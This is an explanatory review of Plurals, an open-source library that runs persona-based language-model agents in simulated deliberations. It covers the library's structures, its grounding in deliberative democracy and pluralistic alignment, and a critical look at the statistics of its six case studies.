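# Plurals: a system that guides language models with simulated group deliberation

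## The idea: many viewpoints in discussion instead of one neutral answer

Plurals is an open-source Python library that sets several language models, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work on one task as a group. Each model is called an Agent and can answer under a persona, a description of a person or role such as a liberal parent or a new employee. The user decides which Agents see which earlier answers, and can add a Moderator to summarise the answers. Joshua Ashkinaze, Emily Fry, Narendra Edara, Eric Gilbert and Ceren Budak built the library at the University of Michigan. They call these groups simulated social ensembles.

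A paper about Plurals went online in September 2024, and Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak presented it as a poster that year at the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The full paper followed in April 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. It won an Honorable Mention, which goes to the top five percent of accepted papers, according to Hindi (2025), in *UMSI researchers recognized with best paper and honorable mention awards*.

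### The argument

In *Plurals*, Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a few companies build a small number of general-purpose models for a huge public with differing values. If one of these models leans towards a viewpoint, its answers reach many people who don't share that viewpoint.

Ashkinaze and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model with no bias. They cite the view that all knowledge is situated, meaning that it depends on the knower's perspective. They add that many open-ended requests have no unbiased correct answer to compare a reply against, and that a test for bias can cover only a small fraction of what people will ask, since they can ask a model almost anything.

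Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) defend the same premise at more length in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even a model that was neutral on average could lean in a particular reply. But they draw a different conclusion, that developers should approximate neutrality because it comes in degrees. They propose eight ways to do so, including refusing the question, setting out every reasonable view, and keeping a variety of differently biased models in use. One can therefore accept that perfect neutrality is impossible and still ask a single model for the fairest answer it can give, so the case for Plurals needs more than this premise.

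Ashkinaze and colleagues use the term "output collapse" for the reduction of many viewpoints to a single answer. They take the pattern from data labelling, where people mark examples for a program to learn from. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) worked with a large set of social media comments in which raters disagreed 35.9 percent of the time about whether a comment was toxic. Standard training keeps the majority's label and discards the minority's. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in free writing, where the idea of one correct answer is even harder to defend.

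Studies differ on how strongly current models pull towards one answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues reported that models repeat themselves and also resemble one another. When they asked 25 models, fifty times each, for a metaphor involving time, the answers fell into two clusters, rivers and weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues ran a close variant on 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 replies, alongside many rarer images, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so there is no baseline for judging the degree of homogeneity. Changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity.

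On at least some subjects, then, models' answers are concentrated, but prompting can elicit rarer ones. That is encouraging for Plurals, which works mainly by prompting. It also suggests a simpler fix, which is to ask one model for several views in a single request. Feng and colleagues tried roughly this as a comparison for *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a rival system, and found that it brought no stable improvement and often produced a stiff "on one hand, on the other" template. They used models from the Llama 2 and early ChatGPT generation, which are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do.

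Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude from these premises that users should choose whose views to include and how the simulated participants exchange them. In one of their two examples, a chief executive drafting a work-from-home policy could collect objections from a network of simulated employees, giving extra weight to the groups the policy affects most. In the other, a housing charity could show its proposal for a homeless shelter to simulated residents one at a time, with each responding to the concerns raised by those before.

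This last step is the most open to criticism, because picking the participants is a value judgement, and so is deciding who speaks first or whose answer everybody else must read. A user who makes those choices moves bias from the model to the set-up rather than removing it. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, call the selection of roles a governance decision for this reason. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proposal that also relies on juries and voting rules, warns in its ethical statement that without transparency or public input, an appearance of democratic legitimacy could hide unrepresentative results.

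Ashkinaze and colleagues reply that Plurals at least makes these choices visible. A developer has to write down who takes part, under which rules, and how the Moderator works, so others can audit those decisions. The researchers concede that the library's defaults are political too. Most of its ready-made instructions tell Agents to build on each other's answers rather than argue, and the researchers keep these templates in one readable file so that users can inspect them.

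The reply works well against the charge of hidden bias, but much less well against the charge that the wrong person is choosing. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, separates outcome pluralism, the variety of a system's outputs, from procedural pluralism, which concerns who has authority over its categories, evidence and way of combining views. Mushkani notes that disclosure does not by itself transfer authority. In the earlier example, the chief executive whose policy is under discussion selects the simulated employees and sets their weights. The real employees might read the record afterwards, but nothing in the software gives them a say in it.

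### Deliberation as the model

Ashkinaze and colleagues draw their rules of discussion from the theory of deliberative democracy, which is usually contrasted with aggregative democracy. Aggregative democracy centres on voting, which adds up the preferences people arrive with, while deliberative democracy centres on people weighing their preferences, values and interests together through discussion. A group can do both by discussing a question and then voting. Formal deliberation often happens in mini-publics, groups of citizens who meet to discuss an issue, usually to advise a government or other body rather than to decide. Plurals imitates a mini-public, with Agents as the participants, a Structure as the format of the meeting and a Moderator to shape the outcome.

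Theorists disagree about what good deliberation looks like, and Plurals follows a common division of their views into two generations. The first, whose best-known figure is Jürgen Habermas, valued rational argument and hoped for a consensus that everyone could accept. The second also accepted emotion, testimony, storytelling and lived experience. Its theorists no longer considered consensus necessary, because people may still disagree legitimately after a perfect discussion, and understanding the issue more clearly is worthwhile anyway.

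Plurals offers instructions drawn from both generations and lets the user choose between them. The second generation better fits the system's motivating complaint that models squeeze many views into one, because a successful first-generation discussion also ends in one shared position. Even with second-generation instructions, a user who asks a Moderator for a single summary at the end can again reduce many views to one.

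Jury Learning, the closest earlier system, aggregates individual judgments rather than simulating a discussion. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280, to predict how each of those people would rate a new comment. The operator specifies traits such as gender, race or political affiliation for the members of a jury, which has twelve seats by default. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median jury's verdict. When 16 online moderators composed their own juries, an average of 13.6 percent of toxicity decisions differed from a standard classifier's.

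The simulated jurors classify in parallel without communicating. Gordon and colleagues state that they do not draw on the deliberative side of real juries, and Ashkinaze and colleagues present deliberation as their contribution. Plurals can also run its Agents in parallel, but it can let them read one another's answers, and they write open text, whereas a juror only supplies a rating.

Plurals' output is harder to check than Jury Learning's. Each juror in Jury Learning corresponds to a real person with recorded ratings, so Gordon and colleagues could compare predictions with ratings they had held back. The average error was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. Plurals is far easier to apply because it needs no such dataset for each new task, but there is no recorded answer to compare with a paragraph written under a persona.

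Ashkinaze and colleagues write that human deliberation inspired Plurals, much as burrs stuck to a dog inspired Velcro, but that the system is not a substitute for it. Human deliberation can be valuable both for its results and for the process, since taking part changes people and a decision may seem more legitimate when the public can follow the thinking behind it. For AI deliberation, the researchers consider the value of the results to be the relevant one, because language models are not sentient and so cannot benefit from taking part. They expect that human focus groups would beat simulated ones if money and recruitment were no obstacle, and they want to learn when simulated groups offer some of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. Plurals also differs from a mini-public, which typically implies a representative sample, in that it can give minority voices extra weight, an ability the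 researchers count among its key features.

### A fourth kind of pluralism?

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment is the branch that tries to account for how much those values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) named three kinds of pluralistic alignment, and most later work has adopted its terms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the three kinds with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

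An Overton-pluralistic model covers the whole range of reasonable answers, from expanding broadly to expanding with exemptions to keeping things as they are. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.

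A steerable model takes on a perspective when asked. For example, if it is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it gives an answer that follows from that priority. Formally, the model receives a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, and its response must be consistent with $a$.

Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer about as often as the population does. If 50 percent of a population favours broad expansion, 30 percent wants exemptions and 20 percent wants no change, the model's answers over many runs should follow those proportions. In symbols, $P_M(y \mid x) \approx P_G(y \mid x)$ for every answer $y$, where $M$ is the model and $G$ the population. A model can match the whole population well and still make large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one 80 percent in favour of an option and the other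 20 percent. A model that swaps the two figures gets both groups badly wrong but still matches the overall support of 50 percent exactly.

All three kinds require somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a model may adopt, and which population it should match. Judgements of this sort were also a problem for the argument for Plurals. Sorensen and colleagues list them as limitations of their own definitions.

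Plurals touches on two of the three kinds of pluralism. Custom personas are a form of steering, and the library can draw personas from a national survey so that a group resembles the US population. Ashkinaze and colleagues add interactional pluralism, which is diversity in the rules by which Agents exchange views as well as in the Agents themselves. For example, two groups with identical members can follow different rules, with Agents critiquing each other in sequence in one group and answering in isolation in the other. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this a "fundamentally different kind of AI pluralism" from those in existing typologies.

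The idea that pluralism can exist in an exchange rather than in a set of answers has some merit. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) describe a model that agrees with each user. It expresses every view across all its users, but no single user encounters any disagreement. They also write about interactional pluralism, but they mean the conversation between one person and one model, so their argument supports Plurals only indirectly.

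Others treat interaction as a tool. Wu and Bodhwani's survey of 70 works keeps the three kinds of pluralism and classes the mechanism a system uses to pursue them as a separate design choice. Ratto and colleagues count structured discussion among agents as part of steerability. *Modular Pluralism* adds smaller models that Feng and colleagues trained on the writing of particular communities, and combines the models' comments differently for each kind. Plurals prompts existing models without training any.

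The second reading is more convincing. Each of the original three kinds of pluralism has a test that a model can fail, by leaving out a reasonable view, ignoring the perspective it was asked to take, or getting the proportions wrong. Interactional pluralism has no comparable test, because a system has it as soon as users can set the rules, whether or not the discussion that follows preserves disagreement. The authors also look to simulated deliberation for its results, so the rules matter for what they help to produce. That result need not be one of the three kinds of pluralism, since the chief executive who runs a memo past simulated employees, for example, mostly wants a better memo.

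## How a simulated deliberation runs

A user of Plurals writes a short Python program that creates some Agents, puts them in a Structure and starts the run. The library sends each Agent's prompt to a language model and pastes the answer into the prompts of the Agents meant to receive it, which is the only way Agents can communicate.

### What an Agent consists of

An Agent has a profile, a task, combination instructions and a model. The profile is text that the model receives before each task. A user can write it, have the library build it from a persona, or leave it blank so that the model answers as usual. Agents normally inherit the task, which is the request itself, from the Structure, but a task set on an individual Agent overrides the inherited one, according to the *Agent Module* page of Plurals' documentation. One Agent can therefore draft a proposal while others criticise it.

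Combination instructions specify how an Agent should use other Agents' answers. The library adds them only when there are answers to use, so an Agent that goes first never receives them. Besides the templates drawn from deliberative theory, Plurals' *Structures* lists one for voting, one for critique and revision, and one adapted from the instructions New York courts give to jurors. The jury template instructs Agents to reach a unanimous decision and to change their minds if the others convince them.

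Every Agent runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, unless the user chooses another model. The library connects to more than 100 models, and one group can mix several. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat mixing them as a rough way to give Agents different knowledge, since models differ in their training data.

### From survey record to persona

A user can type in a persona, such as "a graphic designer", or have the library draw one from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a US survey about politics and elections. The Plurals tutorial *Agents* shows how this works.

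The library first filters the respondents. If the user asks for a liberal, it keeps everyone who chose "liberal" or "very liberal". For a more detailed query, it might keep only very conservative people from West Virginia. If the user asks for a random persona, it keeps everyone.

Next it draws one person from those who remain. Survey researchers give each respondent a weight, which corrects for groups that the sample contains too few or too many of. If $F$ is the set of respondents who pass the filter and $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$, the probability of drawing that respondent is

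$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in F} w_j}$$

Suppose three people pass the filter, with weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5. The weights add up to 4, so their chances of being drawn are 12.5, 25 and 62.5 percent. The third person is five times as likely to be drawn as the first because they represent five times as many people in the population. In the tutorial's examples, a respondent is drawn separately for each Agent, so a narrow filter could give two Agents the same respondent. With these three people, that would happen about 47 percent of the time for any two Agents.

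The library then turns the record into a few plain sentences covering the respondent's age, education, gender, race, party, ideology, children at home, employment status, region, type of area and state. In one of the tutorial's examples, the query for a very conservative West Virginian produced a 49-year-old white woman, a homemaker with some college education who lives in a small town. The user had specified only the ideology and the state. The other traits came from the respondent's record, so the persona's combination of traits occurs in at least one real person.

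Finally, the library puts these sentences into a persona template, which tells the model how to play the part. The standard template for ANES personas tells the model to think, talk and write like the persona, use plain language, avoid being "overly polite or politically correct", and not reveal the persona's partisan or demographic identity. Ashkinaze and colleagues report that models stayed closer to their personas with this kind of wording, though they base this on experience rather than a formal test. The library stores the persona and the template separately so that a researcher can change one and hold the other constant.

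The weights make the personas nationally representative on average, but any one panel can be unrepresentative. A group that makes up a tenth of the population would be missing from about 12 percent of 20-persona panels.

The ANES data come from a pilot survey that the paper dates to February 2024 and the tutorial to March, so the respondents answered before that year's presidential election. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that ANES covers only the United States, leaves out non-citizens, and concentrates on demographic and political questions. They chose it partly because it records ideology, which suits a system built to test whether varied viewpoints improve a model's output. It is less suited to questions like the chief executive's work-from-home policy, because an ANES persona would have a party and an ideology but no occupation, employer or commute, and the model would have to invent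 any of those details it needed.

### Who sees what

In an Ensemble, no Agent receives another's answer. The library sends all the requests at once, and a Moderator, if there is one, reads the answers together afterwards.

In a Chain, the Agents answer one after another, and each sees the earlier answers. *Last_n* limits how many of these an Agent sees. The default is 1,000, which is effectively no limit, but if a user sets it to 1 in a Chain of Agents A, B and C, then C sees only B's answer. *Cycles* sets how many times the sequence runs, and from the second cycle on, the first Agent also has answers to respond to. *Shuffle* changes the order for each cycle so that the same Agent doesn't always answer last. One Agent still answers last in the final cycle, and this matters most when there is no Moderator, because that answer is then the result.

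A Debate takes exactly two Agents, which alternate for a set number of cycles. Labels in the prompt distinguish an Agent's own earlier turns from its opponent's.

In a Graph, the user chooses the connections between Agents. A connection from A to B means that B sees A's answer. Connections run one way and cannot form a loop, which makes this a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The library orders the Agents with Kahn's algorithm. Plurals' *Deliberation Module* sets out the algorithm with an example in which a liberal's answer goes to a conservative and a libertarian, and the conservative's answer also goes to the libertarian. The algorithm counts each Agent's incoming connections: none for the liberal, one for the conservative, and two for the libertarian. An Agent is ready when its count is zero, so the liberal goes first. The algorithm then subtracts one from the count of each Agent that receives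 the liberal's answer, which leaves the conservative at zero and the libertarian at one. The conservative goes next and the libertarian last. If Agents remain but none has a count of zero, the connections form a loop, and the library stops with an error.

A connection is easy to leave out by mistake. The page for release 0.7, the newest version in October 2026, has an example in which one Agent drafts the abstract of a grant application, two others criticise it and a fourth rewrites it. Ashkinaze and colleagues tell the rewriter that the original abstract and both critiques are below, but they connect only the two critics to it. Under the documented rule, the rewriter would get the critiques without the abstract.

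The ban on loops also limits what a Graph can simulate. Ashkinaze and colleagues adopt a definition of deliberation as "mutual communication", but communication in a Graph goes only one way, so the liberal in the example cannot respond to the libertarian. A Debate allows replies, and so does a Chain with several cycles. In an Ensemble with a Moderator, the agents answer separately and the Moderator combines their answers.

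### The company memo, step by step

Ashkinaze and colleagues illustrate the Graph with a company that wants criticism of a memo about a workplace incident. They create four Agents: a woman drawn from ANES, a human resources manager, a public relations representative who must uphold the company's image, and a new employee who isn't sure the company is a good fit. Connections run from the woman to each of the other three.

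The Agent playing the woman goes first and sees only the memo. The HR, PR and new-employee Agents then each receive the memo, the woman's answer, and combination instructions that tell them to critique and revise. They don't see one another's answers. A Moderator reads all four answers and writes a summary. The run takes five calls to a language model, one for each Agent and one for the Moderator.

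Ashkinaze and colleagues call this upweighting a voice. The woman's view can reach the Moderator through her own answer and the three that respond to it, while each of the other views can reach it through only one answer. But the program doesn't set how much more her view counts. The other Agents may dismiss what she wrote, and the PR representative has a motive to. Jury Learning averages the jurors' ratings, so an operator can calculate how an extra seat changes the verdict. In Plurals, a connection only ensures that other Agents read the view, and its effect depends on how the models react.

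Giving the woman extra weight is an odd choice, because the filter specifies only gender and the draw could produce a retiree who has never worked anywhere like this company. If the aim is to hear from women on the staff, a persona written by someone who knows the staff would probably work better than a weighted draw from the national population.

### Moderators, including those that instruct themselves

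A Moderator has the same four parts as any other Agent but doesn't take part in the discussion. Its combination instructions are the most important part because they determine how it combines the Agents' answers into one. An example in Plurals' *Moderators* is to pick the least polarising response. In another example from the documentation, ten Agents with random ANES personas each propose an improvement to their local sidewalks, and a Moderator with a template for creativity picks out gardens, energy-generating tiles and heated paths. Such a Moderator could leave out the most useful proposal because it is ordinary.

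Users can set a Moderator's profile to "auto" instead of writing one. The library then prompts a model to write the Moderator's instructions based on the task. The documentation shows two sets of instructions generated for the same task, coming up with creative ideas for pants. Under one, the Moderator should rank the ideas from most to least creative and exclude the conventional ones. Under the other, it should group similar ideas, remove duplicates and keep the final list diverse.

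These are different policies about which ideas to keep, and the user chose neither. That weakens the defence that Plurals forces developers to write down their value judgements, because here a model writes them. The library lets users read the generated instructions before adopting them, and users who care about accountability should do so.

### How ideals became prompts

Ashkinaze and colleagues based the deliberative templates on a list of ideals by the political theorist André Bächtiger and colleagues. The list gives a first-generation and a second-generation version of each ideal. Two of the Plurals researchers chose the ideals relevant to AI agents and worded them so a model could follow them. They kept respect, with the same wording for both generations. The table shows how they handled the other ideals.

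| Ideal | First-generation prompt | Second-generation prompt | Reason for dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Give rational arguments more weight than emotional ones | Show empathy; value narrative, rhetoric, testimony and storytelling | Kept |
| Consensus | Use rational-critical debate to reach a consensus | Understand each side; clarify the conflict without having to resolve it | Kept |
| Common good | Aim for the common good | The same, but self-interest is acceptable within the limits of fairness | Kept |
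| Equality | None | None | Structures give some voices more weight on purpose |
| Absence of power | None | None | Agents don't necessarily see each other's identities |
| Publicity | None | None | The notion doesn't apply to AI agents |
| Accountability | None | None | Agents make no decisions, so they cannot be accountable |
| Sincerity | None | None | AI agents have no notion of sincerity |

Plurals only partly carries out even the ideals it keeps. Second-generation theorists valued testimony because people know things from experience that others don't. An ANES persona consists of eleven facts and no experiences, so a model that follows the storytelling instruction has to make up a story or stay vague. In Plurals, an Agent with the second-generation template plays a very liberal 76-year-old woman and argues for limits on assault rifles, but the closest it comes to testimony is "too many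 sad stories on the news".

Some of the reasons for dropping ideals are weaker than others. An Agent that comments on a memo decides nothing, but the library also has a voting template meant for final decisions, and a Moderator can accept or reject a task. The person who set up the software should answer for those outcomes, since the software can't.

Similarly, a prompt can ask a model to argue honestly, whether or not the model can be sincere. In an example from Plurals' *Best-of-N Response Selection*, one debater must argue in good faith and acknowledge valid points, while its opponent must misrepresent and deflect. A separate model rates how well each keeps to its role.

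Later changes to Plurals have weakened the reason for dropping absence of power the most. When the paper came out, Agents passed on only their answers, and a user who wanted to attach personas had to program a new Structure. In the current version, Agents in a Graph see the name of the Agent that wrote each answer they receive. The user can choose these names, which otherwise default to "Agent 1", "Agent 2" and so on. In the memo example, the others would now see that the criticism came from "woman". If the user added a connection from the HR manager to the new employee, the new employee would see that the answer came from "hr", and a model playing a nervous newcomer might well defer to it. The names can also reveal an Agent's politics or demographics, which the standard ANES template tells the Agent not to do.

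The loss of equality is the most serious, since the second-generation version of equality includes an equal opportunity to influence the outcome. Ashkinaze and colleagues have a respectable motive for giving it up, because a minority with only its proportional share of a group can be easy to ignore, and an extra connection makes the others respond to it. But an extra connection would do the same for any participant. If the three connections in the memo example started from the PR representative, everybody would have to respond to the view that protects the company's image, and the program would be just as valid.

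Without equality, a run resembles a consultation, in which whoever is in charge decides whom to hear and how prominently. Consultations are useful, but they have less claim to the legitimacy that theorists attach to deliberation, partly because that legitimacy depends on nobody having arranged the outcome. Plurals doesn't require equality, but a user can get closer to it with a shuffled Chain that runs for several cycles, where every Agent tends over time to read and respond to all the others.

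### What has changed since the paper

Ashkinaze and colleagues listed none of the later features on the page for release 0.2.33, which still described the CHI paper as forthcoming. By release 0.7, they had added the visible names and several other features.

Plurals can give a persona a life story. The user supplies a short description, such as "retired teacher from rural Georgia", and a model plays that person in an interview. The nine default questions in Plurals' *Interview-Based Personas* cover childhood, a turning point, family, friends, neighbourhood, a typical week, work, voting and political views, with 250 words for each answer. The model answers them all in a single call, according to Plurals' *Interview Module*, and the transcript becomes the persona. In the example, the teacher grew up in Valdosta, where their parents ran a small farm, and finished high school in 1979.

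No real person takes part in the interview. The description can be an ANES persona, in which case eleven facts about a respondent become up to 2,250 words of fiction. Plurals recommends this for representative panels, on the grounds that each Agent then has both representative demographics and a coherent life story. But the survey weights apply only to the demographics, and nothing in the procedure makes the invented jobs, marriages and turning points typical of people with those demographics.

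Another addition, best-of-n selection, has an Agent write several answers to the same prompt and keep the one picked by a rule that the user writes. One example in Plurals uses it to edit biased sentences, which models tend to rewrite completely where Wikipedia editors would remove a word or two. An Agent produces five neutral versions of a sentence about a "very, very good photographer", and the rule keeps the version that changes the fewest characters. The rule can also use scores from a second model, as in the good-faith and bad-faith debate. With five candidates for each turn and three cycles, that debate needs 30 answers and 30 ratings, while an ordinary one needs six answers. The *Agent Module* page still describes the feature as not implemented.

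Users can now also export a run as a table with one row per turn, containing the persona, the model, the full prompts and the answer. This strengthens the researchers' claim that others can audit a simulated deliberation, because an auditor can check what each Agent received as well as what the program told it to do.

The release notes for version 0.7 also mention changes to Debate that reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. Sycophancy can lead two debating models to agree even when neither has made a convincing argument. Ashkinaze and colleagues cover the changes in one line and don't say what they altered or report a measured effect.

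## What the six case studies tested and found

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested Plurals in six case studies. Two checked whether parts of the system worked as described, three whether the output of a simulated focus group appealed to real members of that group, and one whether a Moderator could refuse tasks. All six ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo or Claude Sonnet. These 2024 models are well behind current ones, so the percentages might be quite different today.

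### Do the parts work as described?

Study 1 tested whether ANES personas make a model's answers more varied. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet for 100-word stances on the four most popular political issues on the website iSideWith. In one condition, the model's only profile was "You are a liberal" or "You are a conservative". In the other, each answer came from a different ANES persona with that ideology. They collected 30 answers for each combination of issue, ideology, condition and model, and pooled them into one text.

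The researchers then measured how repetitive the wording of each text was. The simplest measure is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the other dog" has six words, four of them different, so it scores 0.67. They also applied this to sequences of two to five words and added a length-corrected version of each measure, for a total of ten. With four issues and two ideologies, that gave 80 comparisons per model. The ANES texts were more varied in 76 of the 80 for GPT-4o and in all 80 for Claude Sonnet.

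The eighty comparisons provide less evidence than eighty separate pairs of texts would, because each pair accounts for ten of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore combined the ten measures into one score, and the difference remained large (1.84 times the standard deviation of the paired differences).

The paper also calls the result "almost true by definition", which is right, because thirty different prompts should produce more varied text than one prompt used thirty times. The ANES condition also included the template that tells a model to talk like its persona, which the ideology-only condition lacked, so the demographic facts may not account for all of the difference.

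Later work suggests that detail in the personas adds little variety. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had models respond to 100 creative-writing prompts under 100 personas, each in a detailed and a short version. For example, a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers was shortened to "a PR manager". Personas made the wording more varied, especially with larger models, but the short versions did about as well as the detailed ones. The variety in Study 1 may therefore come mostly from using thirty different people, even if the prompt says little about each.

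Varied wording also doesn't guarantee varied opinions, since thirty liberals can defend one policy in thirty ways. Yao (2026) measured opinions directly in *More Is Not More*, extracting each separate opinion from seven models' answers to 100 questions and calculating how far apart the opinions were in meaning. A one-sentence role such as "You are an elementary school teacher" produced most of the gain in diversity. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently help, and it reduced diversity on three of the models. This casts some doubt on ANES personas, which consist largely of demographic facts and don't include an occupation. But Yao always added the demographics to an occupation, so the experiment doesn't show how much effect they would have alone.

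Study 2 tested combination instructions. The researchers sampled 30 ballot measures from the website Ballotpedia and had pairs of Agents debate each one twice. In one version, the instructions told the Agents to give more weight to rational arguments than to emotional ones. In the other, they told the Agents to value narrative, rhetoric, testimony and storytelling. The instructions were otherwise identical. Twenty crowdworkers then each read ten pairs of final responses, saw both instructions, and picked the response that better followed one of them. They were right 89 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy was 93 percent for the rational instruction and 83 percent for the emotional one.

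So one line of instructions can visibly change how a debate reads. But Study 2 doesn't test whether combination instructions control what an Agent does with other Agents' answers, as they are meant to. A model writing alone could follow either line, and the crowdworkers saw only the final responses, so they couldn't judge whether the debaters had used each other's answers. Most of the other templates went untested, including those for reaching consensus, clarifying a conflict, voting and deliberating like a jury. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that some lines in their longer templates might have no effect.

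### Does the output appeal to its audience?

Studies 3 to 5 used the same design. The researchers produced pairs of texts, one with a single prompt as a baseline and the other with a simulated focus group. For each study, they recruited 20 members of the target audience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants read the pairs without knowing how each text was produced and chose the one they preferred.

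Study 3 tested 50-word pitches for a solar panel product, aimed at conservatives. For the baseline, the researchers told GPT-4o that it was an expert copywriter and asked for a product that would "resonate with conservatives". For the Plurals version, ten Agents with conservative ANES personas each described, in 20 words, the product details they would personally want. A Moderator with the same copywriter profile turned their answers into one pitch.

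The researchers had reason to expect a difference. In pilots, the single prompt produced heavily ideological pitches that, for example, emphasized a company's veteran founder. The simulated conservatives mostly asked for things unrelated to ideology.

Studies 4 and 5 used Claude Sonnet, with a chain-of-thought prompt as a stronger baseline. This prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. In Study 4, liberal parents chose between descriptions of charter schools, which receive public money but operate independently of the local school district. In Study 5, liberals chose between proposals for a homeless shelter in their own neighbourhood. The study used this topic because people often support shelters in general but object to one nearby. The Plurals version began with a draft from the baseline prompt. Three Agents with suitable ANES personas criticised the draft, and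 a final Agent without a persona wrote the finished text.

| Study | Audience | Choices | Chose Plurals (95% interval) | Odds for a typical participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Solar product | Conservatives | 300 | 88% (84–91) | 15.6 to 1 |
| 4. Charter school | Liberal parents | 300 | 69% (63–74) | 3.9 to 1 |
| 5. Homeless shelter | Liberals | 200 | 66% (60–73) | 2.8 to 1 |

The paper's headline figure of 75 percent pools all three studies. Their individual percentages correspond to about 264, 207 and 132 choices for Plurals, which add up to 603 out of 800. The solar study raises the average. Plurals won about 68 percent of the time in the other two, which used a stronger baseline.

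The 800 choices came from only 60 people, so the results are less certain than 800 independent choices would make them. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, uses height as an example. Measuring ten unrelated people gives ten independent pieces of information about a population's average height, while measuring one person ten times gives only one. Similarly, a parent who dislikes something that all the Plurals schools have in common may reject them fifteen times in a row, which is closer to one objection than to fifteen.

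The main statistical test in each study ignored this and treated every choice as independent. On that test, all three results have a p-value below 0.001, meaning that so lopsided a split would occur less than once in a thousand times if people had no preference. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also fitted multilevel models, which allow for differences between people. If $p_i$ is the probability that participant $i$ chooses the Plurals text, the model is

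$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\beta$ is the preference of a typical participant, $u_i$ is how far participant $i$ departs from it, and $\sigma^2$ is how much participants vary. The odds in the table are $e^{\beta}$.

The solar result remains very strong under this model. The school and shelter results are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level, with p-values of about 0.014 and 0.012. This is decent evidence that people preferred the Plurals texts, but it is much weaker than the evidence from the main tests.

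The multilevel models also estimate how much people disagreed. In the school study, $\beta$ is about 1.37 and $\sigma$ about 2.28, which implies that roughly 27 percent of liberal parents would choose the baseline more often than not. The same calculation gives about 26 percent for the shelter and 4 percent for the solar product. Plurals is meant to prevent the loss of minority views, but each focus group still ended in a single text that some of its audience may like less than the baseline.

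The texts are also a sample. In *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, Brysbaert and Debeer (2025) recommend modelling variation between stimuli as well as between participants when researchers want to generalise beyond the items they showed. Ashkinaze and colleagues modelled only variation between participants. The solar and school studies each had 15 pairs of texts, and a few unusually bad baselines among them would have affected every participant's choices. We can therefore be more confident that other conservatives would prefer these solar pitches than that they would prefer 15 new ones.

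A choice between two texts doesn't measure how much better the winner is, either. If everyone finds one pitch slightly better, it wins every time. A large gap in actual persuasion would be surprising, because *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* found that differences in persuasiveness between versions of a message tend to be small and highly variable.

Nobody in these studies bought a solar panel or enrolled a child, and researchers disagree about whether the messages people rate as persuasive actually persuade them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes both sides of the dispute and cites a recent experiment in which the anti-vaping ads that people found more persuasive did more to reduce their later susceptibility to vaping. The choices in Studies 3 to 5 are therefore relevant to persuasion,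 but indirect evidence of it.

### What produced the gains?

Ashkinaze and colleagues published simplified code for the three studies, and it shows that the Plurals texts had other advantages besides the personas.

In the solar study, the baseline model was asked for a product that would appeal to "conservatives", while the Moderator was asked for one that would appeal to the members of the focus group, based on the specifics of what they had said. The Moderator's instructions never mentioned conservatives. The researchers believe that the personas brought up practical concerns that real conservatives share. That may be true, but the word "conservatives" may also prompt a model to write clichés about veterans, and the Moderator may have done better because it wasn't given that word.

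Two easy tests would help separate these explanations. One is to use a baseline prompt that asks for practical product details without mentioning politics. The other is to show the same pairs to liberals. If liberals also preferred the Plurals pitches by a wide margin, the conservative personas would probably have little to do with the result.

In the school and shelter studies, both versions targeted liberals, but the Plurals version also got three rounds of criticism and a second attempt. Criticism can improve a text whoever the critic is. As in the grant-application example, the code doesn't connect the first draft to the final Agent, so that Agent would have written a new text from criticisms of a draft it had never seen.

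These two studies most need a control that runs the same procedure without personas, with one draft, three critics told only to find faults, and a final writer. This control would take five model calls, as many as the Plurals version, while the baseline took one. If its texts did just as well, the gain would come from the extra work rather than the personas. No study in the paper makes this comparison, but it is feasible, since Yao varied personas and interaction separately.

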